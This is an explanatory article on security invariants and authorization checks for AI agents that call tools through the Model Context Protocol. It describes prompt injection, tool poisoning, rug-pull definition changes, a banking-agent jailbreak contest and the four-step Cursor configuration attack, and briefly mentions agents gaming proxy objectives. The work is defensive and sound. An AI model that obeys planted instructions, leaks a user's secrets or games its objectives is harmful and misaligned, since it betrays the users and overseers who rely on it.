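# Security invariants for AI agents that use tools: what must hold between connecting a tool and running it, and how to test it

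## From a connected tool to an executed call

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as programs that can search a mailbox, edit a file or send a payment. The model itself only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and supplies its arguments. Separate software, called the agent runtime, connects the model to its tools, executes or refuses each call, and passes the results back. A call has no effect until the runtime acts on it, so the runtime is a natural place for security checks.

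Such checks matter because a language model receives both instructions and data as text, so it can treat a sentence in a web page or a stranger's email as an instruction from the user. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this to redirect the model's actions by planting instructions in content it will read.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) describes a user who is permitted to read a calendar note and an external tool whose description contains an instruction to forward a secret to an outsider. Suppose the agent reads notes with `read_note` and sends messages with `send_message`, the model obeys the planted instruction, and the user clicks "yes" in a confirmation dialog. The message should still not go out, because nobody has given permission to send anything to that address, and neither the tool description nor the click grants it. Liu also describes a legitimate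 request, in which a colleague with a valid delegated permission asks to read someone else's note. A runtime that checks only ownership would wrongly refuse this request. A control that refuses everything would stop the message to the outsider, but it would also block legitimate requests like the colleague's.

### How tools reach the model

Most of what follows concerns tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) explains that connecting three AI applications to three tools once took nine custom integrations, whereas with a common protocol each application and tool implements the standard once, for a total of six implementations. MCP has three roles. The host is the application the user sees, the server is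 the program that offers tools, and a client inside the host maintains the connection to each server. The runtime's work therefore falls mainly to the host and its clients, though a deployment can also place checks in a gateway between client and server, or in the server itself.

The Model Context Protocol project (2026) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in its July 2026 release announcement, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported fourfold growth over the year. This growth has come with security problems. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, noted both data leaks from working deployments and several critical entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

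### One request, step by step

Before the user asks for anything, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lists the fields of a definition as a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema for the arguments, and optional annotations about the tool's behaviour. The server supplies all of these fields, so anyone who writes the server or breaks into it controls their contents. A tool's name is weak evidence of what the tool is, because names need to be unique only within one server. Two servers may each offer a tool named `search`, and the name a server gives for itself may not be unique either.

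The host then places these definitions in the model's context, the text available to the model when it chooses what to do. Schlapbach explains that the descriptions let a model work out why and when to use a parameter, as well as what it is. Because the model uses this text to guide its actions, it is also open to tool poisoning, which is prompt injection placed in a tool's own name, description or schema. The attack can work even if the poisoned tool never runs. For example, an instruction in a weather tool's description can steer how the model uses the messaging tool, since both descriptions are in the same context.

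A hostile server can set a tool's annotations as it likes, even though their structure makes them look more trustworthy. Annotations include true-or-false flags such as `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. The defaults are cautious, because a tool without flags is treated as able to write and to destroy. In a post on these annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that all of them are hints, and that clients must distrust them unless they trust the server. If a runtime skips its checks for any tool flagged "read-only", a hostile server can avoid those checks by setting the flag.

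Next the model proposes a call. In the calendar example, it might first propose `read_note` with the note's identifier, then `send_message` with the outsider's address and the secret as arguments. Injected text can shape any of these fields. Liu's threat model therefore assumes that the adversary chooses the requested operations and arguments, however persuadable the model is.

After receiving a proposed call, the runtime must identify the principal, which is the authenticated user, agent or service on whose authority the call is made. It must take this identity from a credential that the host has verified, not from the model's text or a claim inside the message. Liu assumes that the host reports the principal truthfully, so an attacker may act through a correctly identified caller but cannot pose as another one.

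The runtime also has to find out which resource the call would touch. An argument such as a file path is only a label. Two labels can lead to the same file, and a label can lead to a file the caller did not mention. The adapter, the code that connects the runtime to a particular tool, works out which resource the tool will open. An attacker can influence the label but cannot influence the resolved resource, provided the adapter is trustworthy, which Liu's model also assumes.

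The decision to allow a call depends on grants and approvals, which may come from different people. A grant is a structured record that permits a principal to perform stated operations on stated resources. It comes from whoever administers the deployment, and external text cannot create one. An approval confirms a particular sensitive action and usually comes from the user. The runtime requires it in addition to a grant. An attacker who cannot forge an approval can still influence the user's decision, because the approval dialog displays arguments that the attacker may have chosen, and users click through dialogs. In the example, a grant covers reading the note but none covers sending to the outsider, so the runtime can refuse to send the message even if the user approves it.

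If the checks pass, the client sends a `tools/call` request, the server runs the tool, and the result goes into the model's context. This gives attackers another way to attack, even if they don't control the server. Anyone who can write a calendar invitation, an email or a web page that a tool later fetches can put text into that context. Error messages can enter it too, because under the Model Context Protocol clients should pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. The model may then propose another call, and the runtime has to repeat its checks because permission for one call doesn't carry over to the next.

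Finally, the runtime writes a record. For a decision about a resource, Liu asks that the record identify the caller, the operation, the resource, the decision and the reason, and that it belong to the attempt in question. The runtime supplies these facts from its own findings. Hostile code inside the runtime's process could still alter them in memory, but Liu's threat model excludes such code.

### What MCP settles and what it leaves to the deployment

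MCP standardises the messages a client uses to request and call tools, and those a server uses to describe tools and return results or errors. It also has an authorization framework for connections over HTTP. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), servers that run as local processes should instead take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings of the machine they run on.

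The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not determine which principal may use which tool on which resource. It requires servers to validate inputs and "implement proper access controls", but what counts as proper depends on the organisation that runs them. MCP only recommends human confirmation. A person "should" always be able to deny a call, and clients "should" show the arguments before sending them. In specifications of this kind, "must" binds every conforming implementation but "should" allows exceptions, so one conforming product can request confirmation before every payment while another never does.

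This is not a flaw in the protocol, since a standard for messages can hardly define which employees may read a colleague's calendar. Liu points out that MCP allows the usual remedies, such as access lists on the server or a trusted gateway, and that a tool catalogue open to everyone is not in itself a vulnerability. Conformance to MCP is therefore poor evidence that a deployment controls what its agents do, and somebody has to specify and test that control separately.

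### Two revisions of the protocol

Under MCP's 25 November 2025 revision, the client and server had to initialize a connection before ordinary operations started. According to Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025), the client sent an `initialize` request with its protocol version and capabilities, the server answered with its own, and the client confirmed. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that an implementation could then issue a session identifier, which later requests had to include.

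The revision of 28 July 2026 removed both the opening exchange and the session. A search call that used to require an opening exchange first is now a single self-contained request, as shown by the before-and-after example published with the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request must now state its protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a server may not infer anything from earlier requests, even those on the same connection.

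A runtime has to apply the rules of the protocol revision in use. Under the new revision, it can no longer check whether a connection has completed its introduction. A runtime that still does so will reject legitimate requests, an error Liu warns against. The release announcement lists "client identity" among the things each request carries, which is easy to misread. The field, `clientInfo`, is optional, and the sender fills it in without the protocol verifying it. Model Context Protocol advises against relying on it for security decisions.

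Servers that once kept state in a session now often pass a reference to it through the model. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) directs servers that need memory between calls to issue explicit handles, which are opaque references to something the server stores, such as a shopping basket. The model receives the handle in one result and passes it as an argument in a later call. An attacker may be able to extract the handle from text the model can see, and a different caller may then present it. Model Context Protocol's non-binding guidance for servers with authenticated callers is therefore to treat a handle as "a name, not a capability". Holding the handle does not prove that a caller is authorized, so the server should check authorization every time.

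Requests over HTTP now repeat the method and tool name in their headers so that a gateway can route or authorize a call without opening its body. An attacker could try to name a harmless tool in the header and a harmful one in the body. Servers must therefore reject requests in which the two disagree, and Liu includes this mismatch among the adversary's moves.

### Invariants and guards

A security invariant is a condition that must hold for every call the runtime executes, whatever text the model has read and even if it follows an attacker's instruction. For example, an invariant might require that every message go to an address covered by a grant. Checks outside the model enforce the invariant by deciding whether each proposed call runs. These checks are called execution control.

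A model-level guard works at an earlier stage, when the model proposes a call. Training, a warning in the system prompt or a classifier that screens incoming text can each make a harmful proposal less likely, but none can rule it out. Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one harmful proposal. If a guard stopped 99 injections in 100, and attempts were independent, an attacker with a hundred tries would get at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^100, about 63 per cent. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but a low success rate does little to deter an attacker who can easily retry.

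One can distinguish an invariant from a guard by changing only the wording of the tool description, keeping the caller, resource and grants fixed, and checking whether the decision on a given call changes. Under an invariant it should not, and Liu uses this as a test. A classifier that reads descriptions is supposed to react to wording. Guards are still useful because they reduce the number of harmful proposals and may catch harm that an overly broad grant would permit, which the invariant does not prevent even when it holds.

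### Eight invariants, and two more

Liu proposes eight invariants, labeled I1 to I8, and built a research prototype, the Handle-Capability Protocol runtime (HCP), that enforces them. The list is one researcher's proposal and no standards body has adopted it, but it is specific enough to test.

| | Property, after Liu | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | Descriptions do not grant authority | Nothing in a tool's description adds to what a caller may do. |
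| I2 | Approval requires a matching grant | A "yes" cannot replace a missing grant; a sensitive action needs both. |
| I3 | Trusted canonical resource binding | The runtime checks the resource the tool will really touch, whatever the caller labels it. |
| I4 | Principal binding | Grants, handles and approvals work only for the principal they belong to; a delegate needs a grant of their own. |
| I5 | Scoped capability invocation | The grant must cover this operation on this resource, and be neither expired nor revoked. |
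| I6 | Explicit source and target transfer checks | When data moves between tools by handle, the runtime checks the handle's owner and lifetime and whether the target accepts such data. |
| I7 | Current-attempt rejection evidence | Each refusal leaves a record of that very attempt. |
| I8 | Explicit protocol and approval context | A request carries the context its protocol revision requires, and an approval counts once, for the request it answered. |

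The eight invariants are properties and do not each correspond to a separate component, so a runtime that stopped matching grants would violate several at once. In the calendar example, the planted instruction has no authority under I1, the user's click has none under I2, and the message fails under I5 because no grant covers the outsider's address. The delegated colleague passes I4 and I5 with a grant in their own name.

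Two further conditions lie outside the list. The first is that a tool's definition must not have changed since someone reviewed it. MCP lets a server change its tools over time and provides a notification for clients that subscribe to it, but the notification doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the change. Suppose `read_note` acquires a new text field labeled "context", and its description instructs the model to fill the field with any other information it has. I1 still holds because the new text grants nothing, and the user's grant for `read_note` still matches, so the secret can leave inside a permitted call. Liu's model assumes that adapters accurately declare what a tool does and which data it accepts, so it doesn't cover a definition that becomes deceptive after review.

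The other condition is complete mediation, which means that every route to a protected effect must pass through the check. Liu explicitly does not claim this for arbitrary program code, operating-system input and output, or all routes through an external MCP server. An agent that is not allowed to message the outsider might also have a tool that runs shell commands. If a grant covers that tool, one command can post the secret to a web address without passing through the check on `send_message`.

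## What gives a call permission to run

The runtime must allow or refuse each call, whatever its route, on the basis of authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines authority as the scope of resources a principal may access and of effects it may produce. For instance, a user has authority over their own calendar and can grant part of that authority to an agent under stated conditions. Four other facts about a call are easy to mistake for authority. All four hold when the model in the calendar example proposes to message the outsider, and only the grant is missing.

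| Fact about the call | What it establishes | In the calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is available | The runtime is able to carry out such a call | `send_message` is on the agent's list of tools |
| The caller is authenticated | Who is making the call | The host has verified the user's identity |
| A text requests the action | Somebody wrote the request | The external tool's description contains it |
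| A person approves the action | Somebody confirmed it | The user clicks "yes" |
| A grant permits the action | This principal may do this to this resource | A grant covers the note, and none covers the outsider |

Authentication is probably the most tempting substitute for permission, since somebody issued the credential on purpose. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may perform the action on a person's behalf. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, cites a vulnerability in the MCP server for Microsoft's Azure cloud that an attacker exploited with a valid credential. Access tokens carry some permission as well as an identity. A token with the scope `email.send` lets its holder send email, but that scope does not specify the recipient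 or the task.

### The grant predicate

Liu considers a call in which principal p invokes capability c on resource r at time t. A capability here is an operation that a tool offers, such as sending a message. In symbols, Liu's condition comes to roughly this:

permitted(p, c, r, t) ⇔ ∃g: active(g, t) ∧ principal(g) = p ∧ capability(g) = c ∧ required(c) ⊆ scopes(g) ∧ r ∈ resources(g)

authorized(p, c, r, t) ⇔ permitted(p, c, r, t) ∧ (sensitive(c) ⇒ approved(p, c, r, t))

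The first line requires at least one grant g that is active at the time, belongs to the caller, names the operation, includes the scopes the operation needs and covers the resource. Because a single grant must meet all of these conditions, a user with one grant to read a colleague's note and another to edit their own note cannot combine them to edit the colleague's. The second line also requires approval for operations that the deployment treats as sensitive.

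Suppose the user in the calendar example holds one grant, for `read_note` on the note. The call to read the note matches that grant on every term and runs. No grant covers `send_message`, so permitted is false and the runtime refuses that call. If the user also held a grant to message colleagues, the capability would match but the outsider's address would not, so the runtime would still refuse. The user's click to approve would not change either refusal, because under I2 an approval counts only when permitted is already true. If an administrator had permitted messages to the outsider, the runtime would hold each one until the user confirmed it.

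The two lines also show why tool descriptions do not grant authority (invariant I1). Neither line has a term for a tool description or any other text the model has read. Such text can change which call the model proposes, and therefore c and r, but it cannot change whether a given call has permission to run.

Liu tested how much depends on this check by deleting grant matching from a copy of HCP's source code. Six of 18 scripted attacks then succeeded, though the intact runtime had stopped them. All 25 legitimate workflows still completed, so a team that tested only legitimate workflows would not have noticed the missing check.

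I5 requires the grant to cover this operation on this resource, but it gives less protection when the grant is broad. A grant to send messages to any address also covers the outsider's address, so a runtime that enforced it perfectly would still deliver the secret.

### Why a prompt is not an enforcement point

Surapani and colleagues argue that a system cannot enforce its policy through an instruction in the system prompt, such as "never message people outside the company", or by relying on the model to recognise a suspicious request, although either would be simpler. Their argument has four premises.

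1. An enforcement point intercepts every attempted call before the call takes effect, and can refuse it.
2. Its decision is independent of the component it is there to constrain.
3. A rule in a prompt, or a disposition that training instils, works only by changing which calls the model is likely to propose.
4. An attacker can shift that likelihood, because the attacker's text enters the same context as the rule.

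A prompt or the model's own judgement can therefore make violations less frequent but cannot enforce the rule. The first premise is complete mediation applied to tool calls. The second holds even without an attacker, according to Surapani and colleagues, because developers train agents on objectives that only approximate what they want, and agents sometimes satisfy the measured objective while defeating the intended one. A check inside the component being trained has the same problem. They add that a model's compliance leaves no record of a policy decision to audit later.

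The third premise is the most open to dispute. It is true of the model that plans the task, but a developer can place a second model between the proposal and the tool to screen each call. This screening model does intercept calls, and it can refuse and log them. With random sampling switched off, it may even return the same answer for the same input. Uchibeke concedes this but objects that adversarial inputs can still shift what the model has learned to accept. The case against the screening model therefore depends on the fourth premise. If the model reads the attacker's words, those words can influence its decision, even if the decision is repeatable. A developer could show it only the structured facts of the call, but a few lines of ordinary code can compare a principal and a resource with a list of grants more reliably.

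Model-level checks are still useful, and Surapani and colleagues recommend them as a first filter. They cite work that trains models to rank an operator's instructions above a user's, and both above third-party content, and work that trains models to prefer safe responses to ones that follow injected instructions. Both kinds of training reduce the number of unauthorized calls that models propose. The agent then has fewer refusals to work around, and the user sees fewer confirmation requests, which matters because people who see too many start to approve them mechanically. The filter may also catch a harmful call that an overly broad grant would let through.

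### Authorization as a function

Uchibeke gives the external check a general form. The paper's specification, the Open Agent Passport, defines a function

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

in which T is the tool call with its parameters and context, P is the agent's "passport", and Π is a set of declarative rules. The passport is a signed credential that lists what the agent may do and within what limits, for example payments of up to $5,000 each. The function returns a decision D, which is allow, deny or escalate to a human, and a signed log entry L. Uchibeke requires five properties:

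- Determinism: the same T, P and Π always give the same decision, with no model involved in the evaluation.
- Completeness: every valid combination of inputs gets a decision.
- Fail-closed: an invalid, expired or suspended passport, or a missing policy, leads to denial.
- Non-bypassability: the tool call cannot execute unless the decision is to allow it.
- Auditability: every decision produces a signed record.

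The published algorithm first checks that the passport is active and lists the requested capability. It then looks up the rules for that capability, denies the call if there are none, checks how thoroughly the issuer verified the agent, and denies the call if it breaks any rule. Only a call that passes these checks can reach the step that requests human approval. This order has the same effect as I2, because nobody is asked to approve a call that the passport does not cover. But the reference implementation does not yet include the approval step, so anyone who needs it has to build it.

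Some of the properties are weaker than their names suggest. Completeness covers only the calls that reach the function, so it is not the same as complete mediation. Uchibeke derives non-bypassability from the assumption that the agent framework calls the check before every tool call, not from the algorithm itself, so a framework that skipped the check would break the property. Liu's predicate includes time as an explicit term, t, but the algorithm reads only the passport's status, so another component has to mark an expired passport as inactive. The function also evaluates each call on its own, so an agent limited to $5,000 per payment could make many smaller payments. Uchibeke acknowledges this and plans to address it in the next version.

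#### The banking contest

Uchibeke's evidence comes from a public contest in which players tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorized transfers. The contest produced 1,151 sessions and 4,437 authorization decisions. The easiest of the five levels had a permissive policy that allowed any recipient and set high limits, and players succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6 per cent). The hardest level used the same model with a restrictive policy and offered a $5,000 prize, and none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

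At the easy level, the policy engine allowed 581 of the 586 calls it received, as its policy specified. The 74.6 per cent therefore measures how well the model resisted persuasion when it was practically the only barrier. The model declined to propose a transfer in 202 attempts, about a quarter, which gives some idea of how much a first filter helps against determined people.

The zero is harder to interpret, because the paper describes the restrictive policy in two ways. In one place the agent has no capabilities and a limit of $0, and in another it may make transfers to listed recipients within set limits. If the agent had no capabilities, the algorithm would refuse every transfer, including a legitimate customer's, however persuasive the player was. The published totals lean towards this reading. Across all levels the engine refused 2,419 calls, 1,453 of them because the passport lacked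 the capability. Only 508 refusals occurred outside the hardest level, so at least 945 of the 1,911 refusals at that level were for a missing capability, although players may have induced some of those calls to tools other than the transfer. On either reading, 879 attempts without a bypass is some evidence that the implementation works. The results don't show whether the policy left the agent useful, because they include no count of legitimate transfers at that level.

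Players also chose their own level, so the two groups may differ. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software and ran the contest. Still, the comparison illustrates how heavily the outcome depends on the policy, because the engine was the same at both levels.

### Evidence and authority

An agent often needs text from outside, so the runtime can't always disregard it. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant whose grant permits it to send a summary to a partner organisation's contact but doesn't name the contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, while a document the assistant retrieves contains an instruction to copy the summary to Bob. Both texts arrive through tools and name a recipient, but only the directory's text should affect where the summary goes.

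Zhou and Zhang explain the difference by separating evidence from authority. The grant already permits one recipient, and the directory provides evidence of who that is, which helps determine what resources(g) contains. The document names a further recipient. Accepting it would add to resources(g), and nobody has given the document the power to enlarge the grant. The directory becomes security-critical because anyone who can edit the partner's entry can redirect the summary, so "trusted" has to mean that the attacker cannot write there.

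A source must have the authority to approve an action, even if its answers are tightly restricted. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft has approval for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". An attacker can't inject instructions into such an answer, but a "yes" from a source without authority can still release a confidential document. A user can also grant authority in advance, for instance by letting a manager's task list direct an agent within a fixed set of actions.

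The problem is harder when the user holds a standing grant to email both Alice and Bob. If the retrieved document contains an instruction to copy Bob and the model follows it, the call satisfies the grant predicate, even though the user wanted only Alice to receive the summary. Surapani and colleagues propose that the runtime label every input by its source and check whether the source that led to a call has enough authority for it. The runtime must then trace which text led to which call, which Liu's grant matching does not attempt. The alternative is to issue a grant for this task alone that names only Alice. The predicate then refuses the copy to Bob without tracing, but somebody has to write a new grant for every task.

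### Who writes the grants

The main objection to a grant check is that security then depends on how well the grants are written. Each grant must be narrow enough to exclude attacks without making the runtime refuse legitimate work, and an assistant that accepts any request a user can phrase needs more grants than an administrator can write.

Some rules are also poorly suited to this kind of check. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes writing each control as a record of the principal, action, resource, precondition, decision, evidence and accountable owner. The rule "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" fits this format because the runtime can look up the vendor before the order goes out. Koch assigns "Supplier ranking should remain fair" to design and later audit because there is no clear test for it at the moment of the call. For rules that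 do fit, it is useful to name an owner alongside the predicate, since somebody has to answer for a grant that turns out to be wrong.

#### Rules written by hand

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the user's son. Any transfer triggers the rule, and if the recipient is not a family member, the agent must ask the user to inspect the transfer. The transfer to the son goes through without interruption, but a transfer to a new employee called Bob would prompt the user. In tests on code-running agents, AgentSpec stopped over 90 per cent of unsafe executions.

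An AgentSpec rule acts only when its trigger and condition are met, so a call that no rule anticipates runs. The author of the rules must therefore think of every danger, and the test for "family member" must be accurate. A rule's response can also rely on something weaker than a grant. In the transfer example, the user's confirmation is enough without a separate grant, and another available response is to have a language model examine its own plan. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for agents that act in physical environments. About 96 per cent of what those rules flagged was hazardous, but they caught only 71 per cent of the hazards, so the other 29 per cent would go ahead under a default of allowing calls.

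*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has the opposite default and blocks any call that matches no rule. Its rules list permitted tools and arguments, such as `send_slack_msg` with `alice` as the recipient. A forgotten rule therefore stops the agent from completing a task but doesn't help an attacker. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the guarantee depends on handwritten policies, which are easy to get wrong, and that automatic updates might loosen them when a tool result contains an attack.

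#### Rules derived from the task

Conseca, the system in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), generates a policy for each request. A generator reads the user's request, context that the developer has designated as trusted, and the tools' documentation, and deterministic code then enforces the policy. When the code denies a call, it returns a reason, so the agent can try something else or ask the user. Nobody has to write a rule for each task, but the generator has to interpret the task correctly and everything it reads has to be safe. If a developer included descriptions from MCP servers in the tool documentation, a poisoned description could influence the policy. The enforcement code would still ignore descriptions, as I1 requires, but it would enforce a policy that the poisoned description had influenced.

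MiniScope starts from the agent's plan and selects permissions that cover it. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it uses information about which OAuth scopes (the named permissions in access tokens) include others, and settles any remaining choice by minimising a cost. The paper notes that MiniScope's own paper does not discuss whether there is only one optimum. There can be more than one, because an agent that needs a phone number might find it in either the address book or the mailbox, and neither permission includes the other. The choice then depends on the costs somebody assigned.

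MiniScope also relies on the plan it is given. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that processes approved records locally with one that retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary to that plan, so an optimiser given only that plan will grant them all, even though the task does not need them. Zhou and Zhang suggest looking first for a plan that fits within the existing grant, and proposing an expansion only if none exists.

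#### When the task changes on the way

Attackers have the least influence over a derived policy when the system finalizes it before the agent reads anything they could have written. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), predicts an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. But for some tasks, the necessary permissions become clear only after the agent has started. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list calls for reading recent messages and posting a summary to Slack, but the system can't determine this until the agent opens the email.

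The current version of Progent is built for such cases and no longer relies only on handwritten rules. A language model drafts the first policy from the user's task and proposes updates as results come in. A solver, a program that decides questions about logical formulas, then compares the calls that the old and new policies allow. Progent applies an update automatically if it only removes permissions, and holds it for approval if it adds any. An update that removes one permission and adds another has to count as an addition, or permissions could be added without approval. This largely answers the criticism about automatic loosening, because an attack that fools the model can only lead to a request for more permissions.

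Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second benchmark, ASB. Only 6 per cent of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, which suggests the burden on a human reviewer could be small.

Progent can send proposed expansions to a human for approval, deny them all or approve them all, but approving them all removes the protection. Even when a human approves an expansion, the approval creates a new permission, which Liu's I2 rules out. Zhou and Zhang's definition of approval allows this, since it covers confirmations that expand a grant as well as those that permit a sensitive operation. In the calendar example, the planted instruction could lead the model to propose a rule permitting messages to the outsider. If the user approved the rule, Progent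 would let the model send the secret, whereas HCP would still block it. HCP would also block the Slack post from Alice's to-do list until an administrator added a grant for it. Progent's flexibility is safe only if the person who approves an expansion has the authority to issue the grant and can see, when approving it, exactly what it would permit.

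## The right tool, caller and resource

A grant identifies the tool, caller and resource by name. For example, it might permit one colleague to use `read_note` on one note. The runtime has to match those names to the program that will run, the person behind the request and the record the program will open. If any match is wrong, the grant predicate can be true of a call that nobody authorized.

### The tool

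For the tool, the definition and the behaviour that run must be the ones somebody reviewed. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, describe two ways in which this fails under MCP. The simpler is impersonation. A hostile server offers a tool called "SecureDocs Scanner" and copies the description, schema and provider name of a trusted product. The user or the model picks the wrong one, and the copy uploads every document it scans while it returns a reassuring result. (Bhatt and colleagues call this tool poisoning, which elsewhere usually means instructions planted in a tool's own text.)

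The other failure is the "rug pull", in which a provider, or an attacker who has taken over the server, changes a tool after the user has approved it. A client may repeat its `tools/list` request, and the server can then return a different description under the same name. Suppose the user approved `read_note` on Monday, and on Tuesday the server adds the "context" field that collects any other information the model has. If the client stored the approval under the tool's name, the approval still matches, and the client places the new description in the model's context. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a faster variant, in which the server lists a harmless schema to pass initial filters, then changes the parameters before the first call.

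#### Pinning the definition

The usual remedy is to pin the tool's definition. When someone reviews a tool, the host stores the server's identity and a hash of the definition, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the definition changes. Whenever the server lists its tools again, the host recomputes the hash and, if it differs, withholds the tool until someone has reviewed the change.

The hash has to cover everything the model or the runtime relies on, including the argument schema and the annotations. A hash of the description alone would miss a new field whose name is enough to determine what the model puts there. The host must also write the definition in a fixed format before hashing it, because a server may send the same fields in a different order. Metere's format for signed server documents sorts the fields first for this reason.

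Pinning detects any change to a tool's definition, harmful or not, so a corrected spelling mistake raises the same alarm as a planted instruction. Pinning also doesn't help if the definition was already malicious when somebody approved it.

A more serious gap is that the definition only describes the tool. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a "Daily Wallpaper" tool whose version 1.0 asks for internet access and permission to change the desktop picture. Weeks later, the provider changes the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads what it finds. The tool's name, version number and definition stay the same, so the hash still matches. If the server runs on the user's own machine, the host can also pin the program file and restrict which folders it may open. With a remote server, the provider can replace the code at any time, and the host has no file to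 hash.

Pinning belongs in the host, because a hostile server may not report its own changes. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula et al., 2026) sorts attacks on MCP by the part of the system that can first prevent them. It describes the host as the last programmable control point before a call, with access to the schemas, the intended action and the state of the system. It finds that most existing defences protect the tool itself, while the host, the network connection and the supply chain of servers have much less protection.

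#### The Cursor flaw

*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) documents a real failure of this kind in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Cursor reads a project's MCP configuration from a file in the project folder. Each entry has a name, a command that starts a server, and the command's arguments. Programmers often share such folders through a repository, so anyone with write access can edit the file. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once and tied the approval to the entry's name.

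The attack that the researchers demonstrated has four steps:

1. The attacker adds an entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints a word.
2. The victim opens the project and approves the entry.
3. The attacker keeps the entry's name but replaces the command with one that gives the attacker remote control of the machine.
4. The victim synchronises the repository or reopens Cursor, which runs the new command without asking.

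The command runs again every time the victim opens the project. According to the official vulnerability record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the flaw affected Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier and has a severity of 7.2 out of 10. The attacker needs write access to a branch the victim uses or to files on the victim's machine. An assessment attached to the record in August 2025 lists no known exploitation.

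Cursor released a fix on 29 July 2025, thirteen days after the researchers reported the flaw. Charikov and colleagues tested it and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt, so the approval is in effect tied to the entry's contents.

The attacker in this case changed a local configuration file and left the server's tool descriptions alone. A host that pinned only the definitions from `tools/list` would have missed the change. Checking tool calls would not have helped either, because the command ran when Cursor started the server, before any tool call. A host therefore has to pin how it starts or reaches a server as well as what the server offers. An approved command might still run a script stored in the same repository, and an attacker could edit that script without changing the configuration entry. The wallpaper example had the same problem,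 but here the host could pin the script too.

A pin depends on the original review, as a later Cursor flaw shows. OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025) reports that in version 1.7.28 and earlier, a specially made installation link could bypass the usual security warning and hide the command from a user who accepted the server. A pin would then protect a command the user had never seen.

#### Signed definitions

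A pin shows that a definition has stayed the same since the host first stored it, but not who wrote it. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt and colleagues propose as an extension of MCP, adds a signature:

1. The provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one, and makes the public one available to clients, for example through a trusted registry.
2. The provider signs the whole definition with the private key. The definition includes the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions.
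3. The client checks the signature with the public key before it shows the tool to the user or the model. If the check fails, the client can hide the tool, display a warning or block it.
4. The client looks for an earlier approval. It asks the user about any new tool or newer version. If the version number is the same but the contents have changed, it reports tampering and asks again.
5. If the user agrees, the client stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the contents.

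The false "SecureDocs Scanner" now fails at step 3, because its author cannot sign with the real provider's key. The author could still sign with a different key under a similar company name, so the client needs a reliable way to match names to keys. A valid signature also shows only who signed. If a legitimate provider turns dishonest, it can sign a harmful update, and the user has to spot the problem in an approval dialog whose text comes largely from that provider.

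If a server presents an older version than the one the user approved, the published pseudo-code logs a warning and leaves the response to the deployment. Unless the deployment adds a rule, the code then stores the older version as approved. An attacker who controls the server could therefore bring back an old definition with a known flaw. The attacker would not need the private key, because the original signature is still valid. A client should at least ask the user before it accepts an older version.

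To detect changes in behaviour, Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the signed definition include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the operations its backend offers. Any change to the contract would then require a new version and a new approval. This works if the provider is honest and the change appears in the contract. But the wallpaper tool can start uploading documents without any change to its contract, and an attacker who has taken over a server can keep sending the old signed definition. ETDI therefore protects well against impersonation and altered text, but does little against a provider or server that misbehaves without changing the definition.

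In a variant of ETDI, an identity provider issues tokens tied to a tool's identity, version and permissions, so an organisation can revoke a compromised tool in one place. Bhatt and colleagues published a prototype but no experiments, so it isn't known how many extra approval requests users would see or how often they would read them.

#### Attested admission

Metere starts from the question of whether a host should use a server at all. Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server without giving the model every tool that the server might offer. In Metere's design, a server publishes a small signed document, called a clearance assertion, at a fixed web address. It identifies the server and states how sensitive the data sent to it may be. The host makes eight checks in order and stops at the first failure:

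1. The document is well formed and declares that it describes an MCP server.
2. It names a signer and carries a signature.
3. The host trusts that signer's key.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The host allows this signer to vouch for the level of sensitivity claimed.
6. The signature matches the contents.
7. The level is at least as high as the call requires.
8. If the document lists permitted hosts, the server's address is among them.

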